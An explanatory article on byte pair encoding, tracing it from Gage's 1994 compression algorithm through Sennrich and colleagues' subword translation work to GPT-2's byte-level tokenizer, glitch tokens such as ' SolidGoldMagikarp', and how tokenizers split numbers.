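# Byte-level byte pair encoding and the GPT-2 tokenizer

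## From file compression to translation, 1994 to 2016

Byte pair encoding (BPE) builds a list of text fragments by repeatedly joining the two fragments that most often occur side by side, often tens of thousands of times. It began as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch of the University of Edinburgh adapted it to split words into pieces for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) uses a variant that starts from bytes instead of characters. The vast majority of large language models still use BPE, as Sennrich noted in the 2026 retrospective *10 years of Byte-Pair Encoding Tokenization*.

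A language model does arithmetic, so its input has to be numbers. A tokenizer converts text to numbers by cutting it into pieces, called tokens, and looking up each token's number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The number is only the token's position in the list. For each entry, the model stores an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training adjusts, and calculates with those. If "low" and "lower" are separate entries, nothing in the input shows that they share letters, so the model has to learn how they are related from the way people use them.

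For most of the field's history, a token was roughly a word, though this still left choices about where to split text. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), in *Between words and characters*, give the example of "don't", which could be left whole, split at the apostrophe into three pieces, or split into "do" and "n't". The bigger problem with using words was that the vocabulary had to be finite.

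### Why the lists were short

Around 2014 researchers began to translate with a single neural network, which reads a sentence in one language and writes it out in another, word by word. At each step the network scores every word in its target vocabulary. Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, set out the sum. The probability of a word y is

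p(y) = exp(w(y) · φ + b(y)) / Z

where φ is a list of numbers summarising the source sentence and the translation so far, w(y) is the list the network has learned for the word y, and b(y) is a learned constant. Z is the same exponential added up over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities come to one. Z is the expensive part. With 50,000 words the network must compute 50,000 products to write one word, and a sentence has 20 or 30. Memory grows in step. At 620 numbers per embedding, the size that Sennrich and colleagues used, 50,000 words need 31 million numbers and 500,000 words need 310 million.

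So builders kept the most frequent words, typically 30,000 to 50,000 and sometimes 80,000, and replaced everything else with one placeholder, the unknown token. The share of words lost this way depended on the language. In one English training text, 2.9% of the words fall outside the top 30,000, according to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019). The figure is 8.2% in the German training text used by Jean and colleagues. German writes compounds as single words, so new words can always be formed. A 50,000-word list covered 90.4% of their German test text, and a 500,000-word list covered 96.1%. Even a list of every word in the training text would have missed 2.7% of the test text.

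The words missing from a translation system's vocabulary tend to be the ones a reader needs. In *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) quote a news sentence about the removal of an "ecotax portico" in the town of Pont-de-Buis. Their French system rendered this part as "Le unk de unk à unk", though it translated the following clause, about Thursday morning, well. With a vocabulary of 40,000 French words, they counted an average of 1.33 unknown words per test sentence. They then had the network point from each unknown token to the corresponding source word, which they looked up in a dictionary or, if it wasn't there, copied. This gained 2.3 to 2.8 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, scored out of 100.

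A dictionary can't handle every word, though. Sennrich and colleagues pointed out that German *Sonnensystem* is two words in English, "solar system", so a word-for-word swap fails, and that copying a name doesn't work when the other language uses a different alphabet. They also looked at 100 rare words from a German text and found that most could be translated from their parts. Of the 100, 56 were compounds, 21 were names, and a handful were loanwords or words with a regular ending.

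Feeding the network single characters instead of words shrinks the vocabulary but lengthens the text. The same German training text has 100 million tokens and 1.75 million distinct entries when split into words, but 550 million tokens and only 3,000 entries when split into characters. Pairs of characters fall in between, at 306 million tokens and 20,000 entries. With longer text, the network's running time grows at least in proportion to length, and information has to travel further between related parts of a sentence. The problem was to find a split that kept the vocabulary small without making the text much longer.

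### Gage's compression routine

Sennrich and colleagues chose a compression algorithm that was already twenty-one years old. Philip Gage, a software engineer, had published it as "A New Algorithm for Data Compression" in the *C Users Journal* in February 1994. The algorithm relies on the fact that a byte can take 256 values, and a short stretch of a file seldom uses all of them. Gage's program reads a block of data, 5,000 bytes by default, and finds the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes. It replaces every occurrence of that pair with a byte value that the block does not contain, records the substitution in a table, and repeats the process until no frequent pair or no unused byte value remains. Then it writes out the table, followed by the shortened data.

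Gage's own example has two substitutions:

- Original data: ABABCABCD
- X replaces AB: XXCXCD
- Y replaces XC: XYYD

Nine bytes have become four, plus a table of two pairs. At its default settings the program would stop after the first substitution, because it skips pairs that occur fewer than three times. A table entry takes about two bytes, so replacing a pair that occurs only twice saves almost nothing. To restore the file, a second program replaces each code with its pair until only original bytes remain. Y becomes XC, and XC becomes ABC. Gage called this nesting the real power of the method. With it, ten substitutions shrink a run of 1,024 identical bytes to a single byte.

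Gage compared BPE with LZW, the popular method of Lempel, Ziv and Welch, on one file, the Windows 3.1 program WIN386.EXE. According to the results table in the Dr. Dobb's archive copy of *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (1994), BPE reduced the file from 544,789 bytes to 276,955, while LZW reduced it to 299,118 or 292,588, depending on the settings. BPE took 55 seconds to compress the file and LZW took 28, but BPE expanded it in 20 seconds, against 25 or more for LZW, and needed only 550 bytes of memory for data during expansion. A single binary file chosen by the inventor is weak evidence, and Gage himself lists a lower compression ratio than LZW among BPE's disadvantages.

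Gage coined the name "byte pair encoding", but Mielke and colleagues trace equivalent algorithms to 1975, for finding patterns in natural language, and to 1984, for measuring the complexity of genetic sequences.

### Merging characters instead of bytes

According to Sennrich in the retrospective, the Edinburgh group first tried keeping frequent words whole and splitting all others into short runs of characters. That worked, but a common word got one token while a slightly less common one got perhaps eight. They wanted frequent strings to get short codes and rare strings longer ones, and realised that compression algorithms already do this. A parallel project had picked Huffman codes, another compression method that gives frequent words short codes. BPE codes are pieces of the word itself, whereas Huffman codes are arbitrary, so the Huffman code for "lower" is unrelated to the code for "low",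 and a new word has no code.

Their version starts from characters instead of bytes. The result doesn't have to fit into 256 values, so each merge can add a new symbol to the vocabulary. Every word ends in a special mark, which lets the program restore the spaces afterwards and distinguishes "est" at the end of a word from "est" in the middle. Merges never cross word boundaries, so the program can work from a list of words and their frequencies without rereading the text. The only setting is the number of merges. The final vocabulary has one entry per character and one per merge; for German, some 3,000 characters and 59,500 merges gave about 63,000 entries.

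The most important difference, according to Sennrich, is that Gage's program builds a new table for every block, while the translation version learns its merges once from the training text, saves them in order, and applies them in that order to any later text.

The code printed in the paper includes a toy dictionary of four words: "low" (5 occurrences), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). With a raised dot for the end-of-word mark, the first five merges go like this:

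| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w e s t ·, w i d e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w es t ·, w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w est ·, w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w est·, w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w ·, lo w e r ·, n e w est·, w i d est· |
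| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low ·, low e r ·, n e w est·, w i d est· |

The first count of 9 is the 6 occurrences of "newest" plus the 3 of "widest". Two other pairs, s + t and t + ·, also occur 9 times, and the choice among the three is arbitrary. Pairs are recounted after each merge because a merge can change the counts of other pairs. At the start, w + e occurs 8 times, more often than l + o, but 6 of those 8 are in "newest". Once the first merge joins e to s, only the 2 in "lower" remain, and w + e becomes less frequent than l + o.

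To split "lowest", which is not in the dictionary, the program spells it l o w e s t · and replays the merges in order. The first three build est·, the next two build low, and the word comes out as two tokens, low and est·. Both occur many times in other words the network was trained on. The word "lower" is in the dictionary but still takes four tokens at this stage (low, e, r and the mark), because it was too rare to produce merges of its own. BPE uses no information about grammar and found the ending "-est" because it is frequent.

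BPE split the full German training text into 112 million tokens, only 12% more than splitting it into whole words. It left no unknown tokens in the test set, compared with 1,079 for the word-level vocabulary.

### The translation tests

Sennrich and colleagues trained English-to-German systems on 4.2 million sentence pairs and English-to-Russian systems on 2.6 million, using data from the 2015 round of an annual translation competition. Their two word-level baselines had vocabularies of 300,000 source words and 500,000 target words. One left unknown tokens in its output, while the other, which was stronger, replaced them using a dictionary. They compared these baselines with two versions of BPE, one that learned merges separately for each language and one that learned them jointly on both. They also tested their earlier method, which kept the 50,000 most common words whole and split rarer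 ones into pairs of characters.

The headline gains over the dictionary baseline are 1.1 BLEU for German, achieved with character pairs rather than BPE, and 1.3 for Russian. With an ensemble of eight networks, the German baseline scored 24.2, joint BPE 24.7 and character pairs 25.3. In Russian, the baseline scored 22.8, and joint BPE and character pairs both scored 24.1. Joint BPE had a vocabulary of at least 90,000 entries, compared with 60,000 for character pairs. BPE with separate merges, which matched character pairs in vocabulary size, scored 23.6 in Russian.

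These gaps are small compared with the noise. The paper mentions differences of up to one BLEU point between models on its development data, and in the 2015 draft, whether joint BPE or character pairs scored higher depended on the year of the test set. BLEU scores alone are not a good reason to prefer BPE to the cruder method.

Joint BPE helped most with rare words. F1 combines the share of the reference translation's words that a system produces with the share of its own words that are correct. For words outside the 50,000 most frequent, joint BPE raised F1 from 36.8% to 41.8% in German and from 26.5% to 29.7% in Russian, where character pairs reached 27.8%. Over all words, F1 rose only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.5% in German and from 54.8% to 55.8% in Russian, as expected when rare and unseen words make up only 9 to 11% of the test text. BPE also kept the text shorter than character pairs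 did, which lengthened the German training text by 29%.

Keeping half a million whole words had not solved the problem, and a comparison by Sennrich and colleagues shows why. They ran two character-pair systems for German, one that kept the 500,000 most frequent target words whole and one that kept 50,000. On words ranked between 50,000 and 500,000 by frequency, the system with the longer list got steadily worse as the words got rarer. It recovered past rank 500,000, where it also switched to pieces. A word at that rank occurs only twice in the training text, too few times for a network to learn much about it.

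Given "health research institutes", the dictionary baseline wrote *Forschungsinstitute*, omitting "health". Joint BPE correctly wrote *Gesundheitsforschungsinstitute* from the pieces Gesundheits, forsch, ungsin and stitute. These pieces don't all match the word's morphemes, but that didn't seem to matter. Joint BPE also made errors, such as translating "asinine situation" as *Asinin-Situation*, a plausible loanword that does not exist.

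A journal and a conference rejected the paper before the 2016 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted it. The association gave it a Test-of-Time award in 2026, when it had more than 11,800 citations, according to the University of Zurich's *ACL Honours UZH Professor for research that helped shape today's AI systems* (2026). Birch said that tokenization had "felt like plumbing" in the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics research recognised with two ACL Test of Time Awards* (2026).

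Sennrich still remembers an early reviewer who objected that a vocabulary of learned pieces could not guarantee to spell every possible word. The vocabulary also keeps single characters, so a word with no familiar pieces can still be split into letters. But the reviewer was partly right. Sennrich and his co-authors conceded in a footnote that a character absent from the training text has no entry and stays unknown. The letter p is such a character in the toy dictionary. *Tokenization* (2024), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, shows the merges turning the invented word "powest" into an unknown token followed by o, w and est·.

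## GPT-2's byte-level tokenizer, 2019

A vocabulary built from characters fails on any character missing from its training text. OpenAI solved this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token produces the probability of the whole text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that a general language model should be able to compute this probability for any string, and to generate any string. Large models of the time couldn't, because their builders lowercased text, separated punctuation from words or replaced rare words with an unknown token before training.

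Computers store text as bytes, so a tokenizer that uses single bytes can cover every string with 256 tokens. But models that used single bytes did worse than word-level models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard test, and OpenAI saw a similar gap when it trained byte models on WebText, its own collection of about 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues don't give the size of the gap. Single bytes also make the token sequence much longer. "This is some text" is 17 bytes but only four GPT-2 tokens, as Raschka shows in a notebook that rebuilds the tokenizer, and GPT-2 can handle at most 1,024 tokens at once.

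BPE over characters shortens the text, but to cover every string it needs an entry for every character in Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters. That meant more than 130,000 entries before the first merge, while BPE vocabularies usually had 32,000 to 64,000 in total. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per embedding, so 130,000 entries would take about 100 million numbers, and the paper puts the entire model at 117 million. Covering only the common characters would have taken fewer entries. A comment in the tokenizer's code, reproduced in the port by LiBai, a library for training large models, gives an estimate of about 5,000 characters for decent coverage of a dataset of 10 billion tokens. But 5,000 entries are a large part of a 32,000-entry vocabulary, and the rarest characters would still be unknown.

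OpenAI ran BPE on bytes instead, as Gage had done in 1994, but kept the Edinburgh group's single list of merges.

### Why 256 tokens are enough

UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, writes each character as one to four bytes. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets out the rules, which give these results for three characters:

| Character | Unicode number | UTF-8 bytes in binary | Same bytes in decimal |
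|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 01000001 | 65 |
| Α (Greek capital alpha) | 913 | 11001110 10010001 | 206, 145 |
| 日 (Japanese "sun") | 26,085 | 11100110 10010111 10100101 | 230, 151, 165 |

The opening bits of the first byte show how many bytes the character takes: 0 means one, 110 means two, 1110 means three and 11110 means four. Every later byte starts with 10. The remaining bits hold the character's number. The Greek capital alpha is number 913, which is 01110010001 in 11-bit binary. UTF-8 puts the first five of those bits in the first byte and the other six in the second.

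The tokenizer has a token for each of the 256 byte values, so it can encode any character in at most four tokens. The letter p, which the toy dictionary lacked, is byte 112. An emoji added to Unicode after 2019 also works, because each of its four bytes already has a token. The tokenizer therefore doesn't need an unknown token. Valid UTF-8 requires only 243 of the byte tokens, because the other 13 byte values never occur in it.

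GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. IDs 0 to 255 are the single bytes, and IDs 256 to 50,255 come from 50,000 merges, the first of which joins a space to the letter t. ID 50,256 marks the end of a text and doesn't come from a merge. In the smallest model, the token embeddings have 39 million parameters, about a third of the total.

### Splitting the text first

Sennrich and colleagues split their text into words before learning any merges. OpenAI found that running BPE directly on the bytes filled the vocabulary with versions of common words, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", because these sequences are also frequent. Each version uses up an entry and has its own embedding, so the model has to learn the meaning of "dog" separately for each one.

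OpenAI's remedy was pre-tokenization, which splits the text by fixed rules before any merging, so that no merge can cross a split. Radford and colleagues describe the rules only briefly, saying that merges may not cross from one category of character to another, with an exception for spaces. The details are in the code, as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) made up of a list of alternatives. At each position, the program tries the alternatives in the order of the table below, splits off the text matched by the first one that succeeds, and continues from there.

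| Alternative | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `'s` `'t` `'re` `'ve` `'m` `'ll` `'d` | an apostrophe and one of seven English endings | 'll in "I'll" |
| ` ?\p{L}+` | a run of letters, with one space in front if there is one | " world" |
| ` ?\p{N}+` | a run of digits, with the same optional space | " 123" |
| ` ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+` | a run of other symbols, with the same optional space | "!!!??" |
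| `\s+(?!\S)` | white space, except for the last character before visible text | four of the five spaces in "     you" |
| `\s+` | any white space still left | a line break between two words |

The contraction rule splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", which is not among the three splits that Mielke and colleagues listed. The rule works only for lower-case letters and a straight apostrophe. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, show that "how's" becomes two pieces, but "HOW'S" and "how’s", with a curly apostrophe, each become three because the apostrophe is split off on its own. According to a comment in the code, the pattern should have ignored case.

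The pattern matches letters from any alphabet, but it splits words at the vowel signs of many Indian scripts because Unicode does not class those signs as letters. It sets no maximum length for runs of digits.

The two white-space rules, `\s+(?!\S)` and `\s+`, handle different cases. When several spaces precede a word, `\s+(?!\S)` matches all but the last, which the letter rule then attaches to the word. So "you" becomes the piece " you" whether one space or five come before it. The letter rule accepts only an ordinary space before the letters, so a single line break before a word can't attach to the word and is matched by `\s+` instead.

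Attaching a space to a word is an exception to OpenAI's rule against merging characters from different categories. Without it, every space between words would be a separate token, and a sentence of five short words would take nine tokens instead of five. Radford and colleagues report that the exception significantly improved compression and fragmented few words, but they give no figures. The attached space also replaces the end-of-word mark of the Edinburgh version. Because the tokens contain the spaces, the program can restore the text exactly.

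The pattern splits "I've 12 dogs!" into five pieces: "I", "'ve", " 12", " dogs" and "!". The letter rule matches "I" and stops at the apostrophe, where the contraction rule matches "'ve". At the next space, the letter rule fails because a digit follows, so the digit rule matches " 12". The letter rule then matches " dogs", leaving "!" as the last piece. BPE merges only within pieces, so it can't make "dogs!" a token, however often it occurs in the training text.

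### From text to token numbers

Once the merges exist, the tokenizer converts any text in five steps:

1. Split the text into pieces with the pattern.
2. Write each piece as UTF-8 bytes.
3. Look at all pairs of neighbours in the piece, find the pair that comes earliest in the list of merges, and join it wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat step 3 until no pair in the piece is on the list.
5. Look up the number of each token that remains.

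The piece " the" starts as four bytes: a space, t, h and e. The first merge on GPT-2's list joins the space to t, the third joins h and e, and the seventh joins " t" to "he", which makes the piece a single token. Tokens made by merges are numbered from 256, so the seventh is 262, the number Karpathy and Turgutlu show.

This gives the same result as going through the whole merge list in order, as the Edinburgh program did, but skips the thousands of merges that don't apply. The code also stores the result for each piece, so it processes a common word only once.

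In GPT-2's vocabulary file, the token " dogs" appears as "Ġdogs". The merges file has one merge per line, written as two symbols with a space between them, so a token that contained a real space or line break would garble it. OpenAI therefore gave each byte a visible character to represent it. For 188 of the bytes, this is the Unicode character with the same number, so A stays A. The other 68, which include the space and the control codes, get characters from number 256 upwards. The space is byte 32 and becomes character 288, which is Ġ. A line break, byte 10, becomes Ċ, and the three bytes of 日 become "æĹ¥".

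The table changes only how the files look and how the byte tokens are numbered. It lists the printable bytes first, so "!" is token 0 although it is byte 33.

### Side effects

Pre-tokenization prevents tokens like "dog!" but leaves other duplicates. In "This is some text", the word " some" is token 617. At the start of a text, or straight after a bracket, the same word has no space in front and is token 11246. Capitalization doubles the count again, so "this" has four entries ("this", " this", "This" and " This"). As with "low" and "lower", the model has to learn from usage that these entries are related.

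A prompt that ends in a space causes a related problem. No word follows the final space, so it becomes a separate token, number 220. In most of the training text, that space would have been part of the next word's token, so the model has to continue from an unusual token sequence.

GPT-2's tokenizer is especially inefficient on program code. Karpathy and Turgutlu found that it uses a separate token, number 220, for every space of indentation in a Python program. The splitting pattern keeps a run of spaces together and would allow merges within it, so they suspect that an additional rule prevented those merges. OpenAI never released the code that learned the merges, which would show whether such a rule existed.

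Some tokens are not whole characters. BPE counts pairs of bytes without regard to where a character ends, so a merge can join two bytes of a three-byte character and leave out the third. Half of the 256 single-byte tokens can never be a character on their own, since UTF-8 uses byte values of 128 and above only in multi-byte characters. If a program displays the model's output one token at a time, an incomplete character shows up as �, the symbol for unreadable data, until the remaining bytes arrive.

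### What "lossless" means

The documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's current tokenizer library, describes BPE as "reversible and lossless". This is true only when the conversion starts from text. Valid text converted to tokens and back is exactly the same, including double spaces, capitals and misspellings. The one exception is a damaged string containing a stray character number from a block that another format, UTF-16, reserves for its own use. UTF-8 forbids these numbers, so they have no bytes to convert.

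Decoding tokens into text can lose information. A model can produce any sequence of tokens, including one whose bytes are not valid UTF-8, such as the second byte of 日 without the first. The GPT-2 code replaces the invalid part with �, and the original tokens can't be recovered from the resulting text.

Different token sequences can also represent the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of " cat", which could be one token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by three separate letters. The tokenizer always produces the same sequence for a given text, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the text's length. This complicates OpenAI's original aim of assigning a probability to any string. The exact probability of a string is the sum over all the token sequences that spell it. GPT-2's usual figure can be computed for every string, but it is only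 a lower bound because it covers only the sequence the tokenizer produces.

Lossless encoding also doesn't guarantee that the model can do anything useful with a text. The tokenizer may split text in a rare script into long sequences of single bytes, and a few rare tokens later turned out to make models behave erratically.

OpenAI did get some use out of covering every string. Test sets for language models came with different vocabularies and different preprocessing, which made scores hard to compare. GPT-2 could be scored on all of them by a formula that doesn't depend on its own tokens:

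perplexity = exp(−log p(text) / N)

Here p(text) is the probability of the whole test text, and N is the number of words (or whichever unit the test uses). Lower perplexity is better. Some test sets contained the unknown token as literal text, which occurs only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of WebText. Radford and colleagues used reversible programs to undo as much of this preprocessing as possible, which lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

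The largest GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight test sets without any training on them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, on which byte models had also lagged. GPT-2's perplexity there was 42.2, against an earlier best of 21.8. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size and the random order of its sentences. The scores are weak evidence about the tokenizer, because OpenAI didn't train the same model with a different one.

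### Reuse in RoBERTa and GPT-3

Facebook tried both character-based and byte-level vocabularies within months. Its RoBERTa model was a retrained version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) replaced BERT's 30,000 character-based entries with a byte-level vocabulary of 50,000 and dropped the preprocessing. The extra embeddings added about 15 million parameters to the smaller BERT's 110 million, and about 20 million to the larger BERT.

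The byte-level version did slightly worse on some tasks, but Liu and colleagues kept it because they thought an encoding that works for any text was worth a small loss in accuracy. They called these early experiments, published no scores from them and left a detailed comparison to later work. This was the first outside test of GPT-2's design, and it showed no gain, at least on English tasks, where unknown characters are rare.

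OpenAI kept the same tokenizer for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and 7% of whose training text was in languages other than English. Given a few dozen example translations, GPT-3 scored 21.0 BLEU from English to Romanian, while the best earlier system trained without translated sentence pairs scored 35.2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) suggested that the cause could be the tokenizer, which had been developed for almost entirely English text.

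They didn't test this explanation, and their other results make it doubtful that it is the full one. GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian to English, well above the earlier system's 33.1, so it could evidently process Romanian with the same tokenizer. It scored 29.7 from English to German, close to the best earlier result of 29.8. A shortage of Romanian training text would also fit these scores.

Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could recover 10,000 common words from each of five distorted forms, given 100 worked examples. It recovered about 67% of the words when a stray symbol separated each letter from the next, but only 0.44% when the words were spelled backwards. The smaller models couldn't recover reversed words either. A GPT-3 token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, so the model doesn't receive letters as separate items. To reverse "objects", it must have learned how its tokens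 are spelled.

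## Glitch tokens and arithmetic errors, 2020 to 2026

A model learns a token's spelling and meaning from its occurrences in the training text, but some tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary hardly occur there. GPT-3 inherited that vocabulary in 2020. In early 2023, two researchers found that a request to repeat one of these tokens, which became known as glitch tokens, could produce an unrelated word or an insult.

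### SolidGoldMagikarp

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) describes how Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across a set of odd tokens while trying to write a program that finds the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen output. Such a program improves a prompt in small steps, which is possible with embeddings but not with tokens, so they were studying the embeddings. They sorted them into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same odd strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

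When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token), it answered "distribute". They then tried twelve wordings of the request on a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Sometimes it replied that it couldn't hear them. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and " guiActiveUn" with either "You are not a robot" or "You are a banana". The two different answers were odd because they had set the model to always pick its most probable token. They guess that several answers were almost equally probable, so rounding errors determined which one the model gave.

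To find more, they put all 50,257 tokens into similar requests. GPT-3 repeated all but a few thousand correctly. They gave the failures to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. Of these, 241 were fragments of ordinary text, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". They classed the other 133 or so as "truly weird".

In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models some examples of repetition, then asked them to repeat each of 85 weird tokens. GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated only 17 of them, but it repeated all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, so strange spelling doesn't explain the failures. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into short tokens that the model has seen many times.

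*SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traced most of the weird strings to a few websites and games. SolidGoldMagikarp is a user of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. Another member, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior*. Ten tokens came from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, and others from Minecraft logs, online shops and the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three are parts of the Japanese for "thirty-one", probably because the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins once sponsored a dungeon in that game. Another group repeats "ÃÂ" to lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters, because each merge doubled the previous string, the same way Gage's program shrank a run of identical bytes.

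### Why the embeddings were barely trained

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested the now accepted explanation that OpenAI learned the merges from one collection of text and trained its models on another, more selective one. A username that was frequent in the first collection got its own token. If the second collection left out the pages where the username appeared, the token almost never appeared in training. Training adjusts an input embedding only when its token occurs, so the username's embedding stayed close to its random starting values, or shrank towards zero if the training method reduced unused weights.

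The best evidence that glitch tokens arise when a tokenizer and a model are trained on different text comes from two models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. GPT-J used GPT-2's tokenizer, while GPT-NeoX used a new one of the same size, trained on the Pile. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested about a thousand suspect tokens in each model and confirmed 200 as glitch tokens in GPT-J but only 10 in GPT-NeoX. They also confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, which OpenAI presumably trained on text more like the tokenizer's training text.

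Glitch tokens can also arise when the tokenizer and the model learn from identical text, because BPE keeps the intermediate steps of its merges as tokens, even if they hardly ever occur alone. One of the glitch tokens is " practition", which BPE needed as a step towards " practitioner". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a later forum post, calls these leftovers "subtoken artifacts" and reports only 13 uses of " practition" in a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, mostly in misspellings.

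Too little training explains why a model can't repeat a token, but not why it produces one particular word instead. When given " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT reliably produced "distribute" and an earlier OpenAI model "disperse", according to a thread archived as *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023). Another puzzle is that the weird tokens' embeddings lie close to the average of all embeddings in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2. Rumbelow and Watkins thought that different starting values might account for this, but they hadn't tested the idea.

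### Finding them from a model's weights

Land and Bartolo were the first to search systematically for glitch tokens, covering about two dozen models with public weights. They began by looking for embeddings with signs of too little training.

Many models store two embeddings per token, one for using it as input and one for predicting it. For these models, Land and Bartolo measured the length of the input embedding, which is usually close to zero if the token never appeared in the input during training.

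Other models use the same embedding for both purposes, which calls for a different measure. At every training step, the model learns to lower the scores of tokens that were not the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all get similar adjustments, so their embeddings end up pointing in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, and compared every other token with this average:

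distance(i) = 1 − (e(i) · u) / (|e(i)| |u|)

Here e(i) is the embedding of token i, u is the average, and the bars denote length. A distance near zero means that the token's embedding points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. They left out tokens containing incomplete characters because those don't work in such prompts.

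OLMo is an open model with public training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare their suspicion scores with how often each token occurred in training. The two were closely related. When they prompted OLMo with nearly its whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 glitch tokens. Testing only the 2% with the highest suspicion scores had found 175 of these, so the shortcut missed few, at least in this model.

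The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. This is a conservative figure, since only 2% of the tokens were tested. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested failed, so some of the untested tokens would probably have failed too.

A single document can be enough to create such a token. The training text for the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for program code, is public, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document that repeats a very long variable name. This can happen because BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it.

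### Newer models

A new vocabulary removes old glitch tokens but can add others. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many strings from the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary, and its glitch tokens included phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 also have glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of " Nameeee", which the models took for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

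Glitch tokens persisted in 2026. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models and found that 17.2% failed in Llama 3.1 8B and 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 0.4% of the vocabulary in Llama 3 8B, but they looked for tokens the model could hardly produce. Tang and colleagues also counted a token as failing if the model misspelled it or gave the wrong number of characters, which happens with many well-trained tokens, so their higher figures don't show that glitch tokens have become more common. For GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, they cite reports of individual glitch tokens, which can't show how common such tokens are.

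One example is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts, but it answered correctly when the name had a space in the middle. Tang and colleagues tried deleting the merges that create the failing tokens, all at once, so that the tokenizer would use smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the failing tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, but it broke so many working tokens that the total number of failures rose. For example, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also stops the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

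GlitchPatch changes the tokenizer's output without changing the tokenizer. For each bad token, it searches in advance for other tokens that encode the same text and that the model handles better, then substitutes them whenever the bad token appears. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average and broke no working ones. Since the text doesn't change, most of these failures must depend on the choice of token.

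### Where to cut a number

Number tokens cause a different problem, even when they are common, because the tokenizer can split two numbers of the same length differently. GPT-2's splitting pattern allows runs of digits of any length, so frequency alone determines which numbers become tokens. Its vocabulary includes 20439 and 76561. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found that GPT-3's tokenizer had nearly all the three-digit multiples of ten but lacked many other three-digit numbers, with no clear pattern.

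OpenAI made this regular in cl100k_base, the encoding for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and kept the same digit rule in o200k_base, the encoding for GPT-4o. The rule, `\p{N}{1,3}`, takes up to three digits at a time from the left, and every number of one to three digits has its own token. All seven-digit numbers now split as three, three and one. People group digits from the right, which gives different tokens:

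| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 987, 654, 3 | 9, 876, 543 |
| Second number | 123, 456, 7 | 1, 234, 567 |
| Sum | 111, 111, 10 | 11, 111, 110 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, each token of the sum comes from the two tokens above it and a carry. In 9,876,543 + 1,234,567, the last column is 543 + 567 = 1,110, which gives the token 110 with a carry of 1. The middle column is 876 + 234 + 1 = 1,111, which gives 111 with a carry of 1, and the first column is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11.

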